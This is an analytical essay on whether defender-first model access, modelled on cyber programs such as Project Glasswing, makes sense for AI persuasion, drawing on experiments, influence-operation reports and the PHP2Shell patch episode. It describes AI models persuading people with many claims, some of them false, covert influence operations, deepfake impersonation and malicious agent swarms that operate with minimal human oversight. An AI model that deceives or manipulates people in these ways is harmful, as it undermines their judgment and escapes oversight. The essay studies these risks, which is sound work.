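# Whether Defender-First Access Makes Sense for AI Persuasion and Influence

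## What is defender-first access, and what would it mean for persuasion?

Defender-first access is a release policy in which an artificial intelligence developer gives a capable model to vetted defenders for a period before attackers or the public can use it. It became prominent in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing and gave its most cyber-capable model, Mythos, to a small group of organizations to find and fix flaws in their software. OpenAI also runs a tiered access program for defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading labs as converging on selective access.

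People have asked more recently whether the policy would also help against AI that changes what people believe and do. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its latest model persuades people far better than any earlier one. It could release the model to everyone, hold it back, or give it to defenders first. For the last option, someone would have to decide who the defenders are and what they should do with the months they gain.

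The supposition is fairly close to the present. Early AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than human communicators. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. In text conversations about British policy, 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved their partners' agreement by 8.3 points on a 0-to-100 scale compared with a control group. The models moved it by 4.6 points more. All six were already public products, so defenders can no longer get a head start at this level of skill, and the policy could only apply to more persuasive systems. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research organization Forethought, places mid-2026 systems between the professional and peak human levels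 in the laboratory, but only between the median and professional levels in the wider world. The essay defines "superhuman" as meaningfully better than the best human persuaders on several dimensions.

### Early access and the time it buys

Differential access is the wider strategy of shaping who gets a capability, and with what support, so that defenders gain more than attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) coined the term in 2025, and its *Asymmetry by Design* describes a continuum based on risk. Developers promote low-risk tools as widely as possible. As the risk rises, they control distribution and favor certain defenders, and they limit the most dangerous capabilities to a select few. Defender-first access belongs toward the restrictive end. But differential access doesn't always involve withholding a capability, and it also includes, for example, a grant that helps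 a hospital install an existing security product.

An adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a dual-use capability (one with both harmful and useful applications) and its wide availability. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* proposed the idea as an alternative to restricting dangerous models indefinitely. Building the best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of performance falls fast. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Restrictions therefore delay wide access, and the value of the delay depends on what people do with it. Toner's examples from biosecurity include stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Neither requires an advanced model. This matters for persuasion too, because a defense that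 anybody could build today doesn't justify early access.

Software defenders used to get their head start from disclosure rules, under which whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret until a fix exists. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on model release, argues that once attackers and defenders use the same AI model, the head start depends on when and how the laboratory releases that model.

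### Persuasion, manipulation and influence operations

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on language models, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion uses open argument and evidence, as when a doctor shows a smoker the survival figures. People can inspect the reasons and say afterwards why they changed their minds. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgment by covertly exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, as when a salesman invents a deadline so that a customer will not compare prices. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is one form of manipulation.

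Some writers, including Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion. Simon complains that people easily conflate it with manipulation. Experimenters mostly use the word to cover both, because people and models instructed to change someone's mind tend to mix the two. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines both terms fairly carefully but concedes that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a speaker who cites only true facts but leaves out those that hurt their case falls somewhere in between.

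Listeners also can't reliably tell persuasion from manipulation. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A developer who hoped to release persuasion but withhold manipulation would find that the same model does both, often in the same conversation.

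An influence operation is an organized, usually covert, campaign to change what a target audience believes or does. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) makes covertness or deception part of the definition, which excludes ordinary advertising and campaigning. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two current cases, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators set up a fake research body for Latin America, the Social Research Center, and ran it through an invented identity. Much of the center's published material appeared to be original work by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The deception in that material was about who ran the center, so a reader could have checked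 every sentence without discovering it.

Prebunking and debunking are the two standard ways of protecting an audience. Prebunking warns people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they encounter it, as when an election office tells voters that a forged recording of a candidate may circulate in the final week. Debunking corrects a false claim after people have encountered it or come to believe it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent, and the effect was still present two months later.

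### Two arguments for extending the policy

In *Beyond Glasswing*, an article in the national-security publication Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) expect managed access and adaptation buffers to become "increasingly relevant as capabilities advance in other domains". They point out that developers' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company watches for, already track persuasion as well as biology and automated AI research. They expect this wider relevance because they think that, whatever the capability, the danger usually lies in change that happens faster than institutions can adapt.

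But persuasion comes up only in that list. Everything Ee and Kraprayoon write about using the time well concerns software, from choosing which defenders need help first to getting working tools into under-resourced utilities and hospitals. They also warn that a buffer can be wasted. China's strict Covid controls held the virus off for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western ones and few of the vulnerable elderly took them, so ending the policy brought a wave of deaths. The comparison depends on having something like a vaccine to distribute. Software has patches, but it is unclear whether there would be any equivalent for persuasion.

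Ginis and Klein go further in an opinion piece published at about the same time in the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*. Ginis is a professor of mathematics, physics and AI in Brussels, and Klein co-founded the organization Public AI. "Our minds, too, need a Glasswing," they write, and sketch what one might contain, beginning with a shared registry of manipulation techniques. They start from the fact that Anthropic did not train Mythos to hack. The ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They argue that improvements in language and reasoning also make a model better at understanding and influencing people, so one should assume that models of the Mythos class have become more persuasive.

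This is partly right, since the models that beat the debaters were general-purpose products working from a prompt. But in a study of 19 models and more than 42,000 people that Simon summarizes, additional training aimed at persuasion increased persuasiveness more than model size did. Someone with an older model and the right training data might therefore gain more by training it than by waiting for the next release, and a buffer that covers only the newest model would not prevent this.

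Another difficulty is that much of the harm Ginis and Klein describe involves no attacker. Some chatbots tell people what they want to hear because developers have optimized them to be agreeable. Recommendation systems select content that holds people's attention, and that content gradually shapes their beliefs. Keeping a model from malicious users for six months would not change either kind of system.

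Ginis and Klein acknowledge two limits to the comparison with software. The first is that human cognition, unlike software, has no intended function. Engineers can agree that a flaw is a flaw because the program does something its makers never meant it to do, but there is no specification for checking a change of opinion, so it is much less clear what counts as exploitation and what counts as legitimate persuasion. The second is that the people affected are often the last to realize that anything has happened.

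The other limit, which they consider more fundamental, is funding for defense. Software has owners who will pay to protect it, but nobody owns human attention in that way. Investment also depends on somebody detecting the harm. A company notices when money disappears from its account, whereas a person whose belief has shifted typically justifies the new belief afterwards.

### Four kinds of influence capability

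How much these limits matter depends on the kind of influence. "Influence capability" covers at least four things, and a model could be very good at one and unremarkable at the others.

In **one-to-one conversation**, the model talks with a single person and answers that person's objections. Most experiments on AI persuasion now measure this, and both limits apply fully to it. The exchange looks like ordinary argument, the listener may be glad to have had it, and no third party has an obvious reason to pay for protection. For now, the main restraint is the difficulty of getting the conversation started. Simon considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions, a median of 14 minutes of text conversation with paid participants, are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

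**Mass content.** The model produces many posts, comments, images and articles in many languages, and no single item has to be especially convincing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese in origin, that generated comments and images blaming data center construction for rising household electricity prices. A more eloquent model would add little to such a campaign if hardly anyone sees the output. Distribution seems to matter more. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that operations that placed false stories in established media appeared to reach a wider audience than those relying on fake social media accounts. Editors are therefore among the possible defenders, and they have a professional interest in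 checking who wrote an article.

**Impersonation** uses cloned voices, fake video or forged identities to mislead the target about who is speaking. Ginis and Klein cite a 2024 case in which the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million in Hong Kong after an employee joined a video call where every other participant was an AI-generated likeness. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, adds reports of state-linked actors who used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. The two limits nearly disappear here, because payment approval has an intended function, everybody agrees that a forged colleague subverts it, and the company that lost the money will pay to prevent it from happening again.

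**Coordinated fake accounts.** Here the operator manufactures the appearance that many independent people agree. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on African information environments, separates automated botnets from coordinated synthetic personas, which have distinct identities but remain largely under human direction, and both of these from swarms. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

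- they keep persistent identities and memory;
- they coordinate toward shared objectives while varying tone and content;
- they adapt in real time to engagement and to human responses;
- they operate with minimal human oversight;
- they can deploy across platforms.

Older operations fell well short of this. When Russia's Internet Research Agency operated on Twitter in 2016, one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that much of what they expect from swarms is projection. They most fear that swarms will create false consensus, since people adjust their views to what their peers seem to think.

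The limits apply only partly to fake accounts. A platform can ban fake accounts without judging whether their posts are true, so there can be an agreed standard for defending platforms, which there isn't for defending cognition. Platforms also have owners, but it is less certain that they want to pay for defense, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

Defender-first access could therefore make sense for one of these capabilities and be pointless for another. In each case, its advocates have to say what the equivalent of a patch is, who installs it, and whether early access to the model helps defenders make it. Engineers write a software patch once, and it closes the same hole on every machine that receives it. A prebunking lesson has to reach people one at a time, and each of them has to remember it. A rule that finance staff must call back on a known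 number before releasing a payment is much more like a patch, but a company can adopt that rule without early access to a model. The case for early access looks better for a platform team building a detector for swarms, because the team may need samples of the new model's writing before attackers start using it.

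## Why does a head start help the defenders of software?

Attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws in much the same way, so a model that is good at finding them helps both. But an attack only works if the flaw is still there. A defender who finds it first can remove it, and after that even a much better model won't find it.

### From a flaw to a patch

In most repairs, a model reads the code and reports a suspected flaw, and a person then tries to reproduce it, because models raise false alarms. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives results for open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 suspected flaws that Mythos rated as serious. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent deserved a high or critical rating.

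The finder then tells the maintainers, the people who look after the code, and keeps the details from everyone else. By convention the finder publishes after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix comes out if the maintainers are quicker. The maintainers write the fix and test that it doesn't break anything else. This took two weeks on average for the serious flaws that Mythos found. Then they release the new version, and users have to install it.

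Releasing a patch reveals the flaw, since attackers can compare the new code with the old. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) describes an emergency patch in July for WordPress, a program that runs websites. Attackers were using the flaw about an hour and a half after the patch came out. A head start therefore has to be long enough for defenders to find the flaw and install the patch, or at least to get the patch to the most important users before the public announcement.

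Still, once users install a fix, it protects them from every attacker who tries to exploit that flaw. The maintainers don't need to know who the attackers are or how many exist. For example, Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The maintainers have since patched it, and a device with the patch is safe from that attack whichever model the attacker has.

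### Who gets the model first

IAPS divided its continuum of access into three tiers in *Asymmetry by Design*, which appeared in May 2025, almost a year before Glasswing:

- Promote access. Besides opening a low-risk tool to everyone, the developer can push defenders to adopt it, for instance with early access and subsidies for start-ups that protect critical infrastructure.
- Manage access. The developer checks who its customers are and controls which functions each of them may use. Vetted researchers might be allowed to generate exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) while the developer monitors them.
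- Deny by default. A few heavily vetted defenders get access, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments do.

The choice also depends on the defender. IAPS asks how securely an organization could handle the tool and how many others rely on it, and the more capable the model, the more mature the defender has to be. A small hospital with no security staff is therefore among the least likely to qualify, even though it badly needs help. To get around this, IAPS suggests that developers could favor defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers, or that whoever controls the model could run tests for organizations that never use it themselves.

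Glasswing began near the strict end. Anthropic (2026) announced it on April 7 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. Most of them write or protect software that others depend on. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own systems. Mozilla, which tested the same model, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

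In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its program for verified security professionals and created three access tiers, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that at least 129,000 flaws had been verified through Glasswing by then.

OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, was closer to managed access from early on. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company was moving in April from restricting what its models can do toward verifying who uses them. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and built GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that is more permissive with vetted users. OpenAI still prohibited these users from, for example, creating malware or testing systems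 without authorization. It also committed $10 million in usage credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

At the end of April, OpenAI promised to extend its cyber program to governments "at every level", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. By the summer it also had a separate program for repairing open-source projects, Patch the Planet, under which an outside security firm audited PHP.

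SecurityBrief US reported that OpenAI does not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and prefers to rely on verification and accountability. Verifying thousands of users, however, gives impostors more chances to get in. Anthropic picked a few partners whose repairs would protect the most people, but this leaves small organizations waiting for someone else's patch. Anthropic's new tiers make the two programs look more alike than they did in April.

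### Finding outruns fixing

Both companies' models find flaws faster than people can repair them. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The patch count was low partly because most of the 90-day periods had only just started and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also called the low count "a genuine problem", because Mythos was adding work to an already overloaded system.

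The problem was still there in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings from Anthropic, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, which is still only about 12 percent. The two counts apparently cover different things, and it isn't clear how to reconcile them.

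Some of the findings also waste the maintainers' time. VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates, nearly eight times the number of fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

These ratios may make the program look worse than it is, since fixing a few dangerous flaws matters more than fixing many harmless ones. VulnCheck knew of only two cases of attackers exploiting any of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic. The fixes may have come in time, or attackers may never have been interested in these flaws.

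Vulnerabilities get fixed faster when the people who find them own the code. Businesses that used Claude Security, a scanning product built on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. They could fix their own programs as soon as they learned of a flaw, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on coordination with outsiders.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complains that Anthropic won't release the details that would settle the matter. If he is right, Glasswing gave its partners publicity and free labor but no head start, because attackers could already find the same flaws. Anthropic agrees that public models find many vulnerabilities, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting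 vulnerabilities. The benefit of withholding Mythos therefore depends on a fairly narrow set of difficult flaws.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on some 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. Defenders had a head start of about ten weeks, and the process went reasonably well, though almost every step caused trouble.

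The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the flaws back to 2024. A developer working through the results of an external audit noticed that PHP could mishandle its memory when a request used too much of it. Nobody found a way to turn this into an attack. Every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs, and the security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

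On August 11, 2026, Calif, the firm auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, reported that an outsider with no password could use a flaw in PHP to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The two independent reports suggest that attackers with comparable tools could have found the flaw too.

The Foundation's security staff then gave the repair top priority and eventually worked on it around the clock. They were also dealing with a large number of AI-assisted reports. Since July the security team had published 15 vulnerabilities and reviewed more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors who read every report themselves before giving a verdict.

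Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that the plan was to get fixes to the biggest web hosts before the public release. This was a second head start, for the people who install patches rather than those who write them. Everybody involved agreed to an embargo, a promise to keep quiet until a set date, but it broke two days early. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, recounts how this happened on October 20. Someone posted about the flaws anonymously, screenshots spread on social media, and then the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The maintainers then released the fixes a day earlier than planned.

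Chainguard, a software supplier, shipped the fixes before the embargo lifted, and the PHP Foundation accused it of breaking the embargo, according to Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*. Chainguard's chief executive answered that reports of attacks justified shipping the fixes. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. In any early-access scheme, a defender who protects its own customers ahead of time may expose everyone else's.

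Some attackers were early as well. Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt on October 17, four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whittaker suspects that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. When the patches arrived, many operators had to work out whether they were running PHP at all, and then where to get the new version. Arghire (2026) pointed out in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers were running outdated versions.

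Reports of the damage conflict. On October 22, Arghire wrote of mass activity shortly after the release, but by October 30 Whittaker thought coordination had largely averted a wave of hacks. On November 4, a headline by Ferreira (2026) in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* described the exploit as ravaging servers. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The early distribution to hosts probably helped, but the flaws were also hard to exploit, so it's difficult to know how much it helped.

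The October fix was also incomplete. Another release in November repaired it along with other critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Within days, Arghire reported a new flaw that reopened the same route into servers (2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

### Biology, where there is no patch

OpenAI applied the same idea to biology in May 2026 with its Rosalind Biodefense program. The human immune system can't be patched like software, so defenders instead prepare to detect outbreaks while they are still small enough to contain, and prepare countermeasures such as tests, drugs and vaccines.

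Almost everything after the discovery is slower than in software. Somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, and health workers have to give it to one person at a time. Some people will refuse it, as many elderly people did in the Chinese case that Ee and Kraprayoon describe. A pathogen can also mutate until the vaccine no longer works well.

But this slowness is a reason to start early. If a vaccine takes a year to develop and a model shortens that to eight months, defenders who get the model first benefit even though they never close the weakness completely. Other protections, such as the stockpiles of protective equipment that Toner mentions, don't need the model. So a head start can help without a patch, but only if the model improves something the defenders can prepare.

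### Six conditions

From these cases one can derive what has to be true for a head start to pay:

1. Attackers lack the capability in the meantime. If they can steal, buy or download an equivalent model, the defenders have no head start. In software the period is short, since open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) trail the best closed ones by only some months.
2. The capability reveals specific weaknesses. In 2024 the PHP team had a general worry about memory, and the work stalled. In 2026 it had a demonstrated attack, and the work became urgent.
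3. An identifiable party can fix them. Somebody needs authority over the weak spot, and also the time and money to use it.
4. The fix reaches most of the targets. A patch that exists but that nobody installs mainly helps attackers, who can learn from it.
5. The fix lasts. It should stop the next variation on the attack as well as the one that the defenders tested.
6. It is clear who counts as a defender. A security firm that breaks into a client's network uses the same tools as a criminal, but the client's permission separates the two. The developer, or a government that wants control of the list, can at least ask for proof of it.

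To estimate how many attacks a head start prevents, we can multiply the success rates of finding flaws, fixing them, distributing the fixes and making them last. Suppose that early access uncovers half of the flaws attackers would later have used, that maintainers fix 80 percent of those, that the fixes reach 80 percent of machines and that 90 percent of them hold. The head start then prevents 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 29 percent, of the attacks. If maintainers fix only 12 percent of the flaws found, it prevents about 4 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that all flaws are equally dangerous and that attackers don't switch to another flaw when one is fixed. But the example illustrates why a model that is very good at finding flaws may achieve little if one of the later steps nearly fails.

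Some of the conditions also conflict. Telling more web hosts about a flaw in advance gets the fix to more websites, but more people can then leak the flaw.

In one Glasswing case, Mythos helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer without fixing any software. The attacker had tried to deceive people by taking over a customer's email account and making spoof phone calls. But this protection lasts only while the bank keeps checking its payments, so it has to continue after attackers get similar models.

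## How well does AI change minds, in experiments and in real campaigns?

Giving defenders early access to a persuasive model makes sense only if the model would do real damage when used by others. The evidence that AI is more persuasive than experts comes from experiments. There is much less evidence of its influence in elections and covert campaigns, and people disagree about why.

### The contest with expert persuaders

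The debaters who lost to AI took part in a larger project. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation of up to ten turns. They discussed the proposal with a person or an AI model, except in the control group, where an AI model chatted with them about something unpolitical. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human.

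The human persuaders came from four groups: members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, championship debaters, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters had about an hour and a half of live practice beforehand. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They received the topics a week in advance and earned £140 an hour, and the experts could win bonuses of £1,000.

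AI was more persuasive than all four human groups. The canvassers moved their partners by 6.9 points, and AI moved its partners 5.9 points more than that. AI's lead over the debaters depends on how one combines the studies, and is 4.6 points on one estimate and 6.0 in the first study alone. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. The most persuasive of the 275 humans had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9. These individual estimates are rough, because a debater held only about 18 conversations on average.

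The setting probably favored the AI. Canvassers normally work face to face, but here everybody had to type, and the software blocked pasting. Participants also didn't know their persuaders, and a friend or family doctor may well have an influence that AI can't match.

### More claims in less time

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. To test whether this explained the lead, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the models to human speed and asked them for messages of human length. These models did no better than debaters who had by then practiced with a coaching tool. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error under two points.

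People seem to respond to the number of claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for it, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans. The evidence is still partly correlational, since slowing a model changes its speed, length and content all at once. The results also suggest diminishing returns, because the slowed models made two-thirds fewer claims but lost less than a third of their effect.

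Earlier findings are consistent with this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments with 76,977 participants, which include the comparison of 19 models that Simon summarizes. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), a commentary in *Science*, reported that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of attitude change, while tailoring the message to the person added less than one point.

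Between 15 and 40 percent of those claims were false, depending on the model. Newer models may be able to persuade with a smaller share of false claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an August 2026 experiment in which the chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the earlier average, and 95.7 percent of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. People's views shifted less in that experiment when they knew the chatbot's purpose was to persuade them.

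AI seems to have less of an advantage over people when volume matters less. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), independent raters judged anonymized Oxford-style debates between a language model and human experts. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. It scored higher than the experts for clarity and confidence but about the same for evidence and convincingness.

### From opinions to actions

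In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group and the model raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. (The first version of the paper put it at nearly three times.)

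Linch thinks the researchers substantially overstate this result, because people may treat fractions of a pound differently from real donations. The firm's record supports the objection. It had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, so the experiment didn't test the canvassers on the kind of donations they raise in their jobs.

Petitions are a somewhat better test, because signing one has a use outside the experiment. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked with AI models about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signatories only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. In the second of two studies, a few minutes of conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage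 points.

However, the models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05 in the first study, and a statistically insignificant 0.18 in the second). Packing the conversation with information was effective at changing opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. A developer who tests a new model only on opinions could therefore miss its ability to mobilize supporters, which may matter more to a political campaign.

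### Elections, and how long the effects last

A team led by David Rand and Gordon Pennycook tested AI persuasion during real election campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. In the American experiment, about two months before the 2024 vote, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video ads tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

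According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, said they had changed how they intended to vote, but nobody checked how they actually voted. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the publisher's press release, cautions that the effects may not carry over to real campaigns. Argyle notes that the effects were smallest in the polarized United States and concludes that AI is a very good persuader but probably not a superhuman one.

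These results look inconsistent with *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders. The two averages differed by 0.02 standard deviations. But the search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 tested a single written message with no conversation. Results also varied a lot between studies. The model, the format and the topic together seemed to explain most of this variation, though with only 12 data points this could easily be a coincidence. The parity was real for the systems of the time, but it is weak evidence of how a 2026 model would perform in live conversation.

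The effects fade. In the United States, about a third of the initial shift remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. In the British experiments of 2025, about half remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered again about policy, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. A campaign would therefore have to reach voters shortly before they vote or talk to them repeatedly, though it is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

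### What happened in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI heavily in 2026, but mostly to make advertisements. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September, up from 33 in May. Campaigns had spent just under $80 million on them. By late October, spending had reached at least $187 million, about 90 percent of it by Republicans, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). The true total is higher because many states don't require labels and the project's researchers miss less obvious uses, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*.

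This money bought video ads that viewers couldn't reply to, which is quite different from what the experiments tested. PolitiFact describes ads in which a lifelike imitation of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, calls Jesus "a radical feminist". Republicans told Axios that AI ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). So AI made the video cheaper to produce, but the campaign still paid the usual price to show it.

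Chatbots that text voters resemble the experiments more closely. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports on Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but used the chatbots anyway to make voters feel listened to. The bots work from material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that they also record what each voter cares about, information that campaigns can use in later messages. Some people in the texting industry expect the chatbots to be revolutionary, while others think political texts are annoying whether a person or a bot writes them.

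In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 longer exchanges. If everyone who replied moved by 10 points, as in the Canadian and Polish experiments, the average shift across all 100,000 would be 0.17 points. The actual shift may be smaller, since people who answer a candidate's text are probably friendlier to the candidate than those who ignore it.

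### Can polling misses show that AI messaging failed?

Tadepalli relies mainly on the polls, arguing that if AI messaging had changed minds, voters should have swung late toward the side that used it most, and the polls would have missed part of that swing. Republicans did most of the AI advertising, so they should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

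This is weaker evidence than it seems. Polls reflect persuasion that has already happened, so the effect of an ad that worked in September would show up in the October polls and cause no miss. Only persuasion after the last polls could cause one. Polls also miss for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as supporters of one party answering less often or pollsters misjudging who will turn out, and these errors can easily reach several points. If an ordinary ad moves opponents by about one point and the effect fades within weeks, nobody could detect it within a four-point miss, and Republicans might have done slightly worse without the ads.

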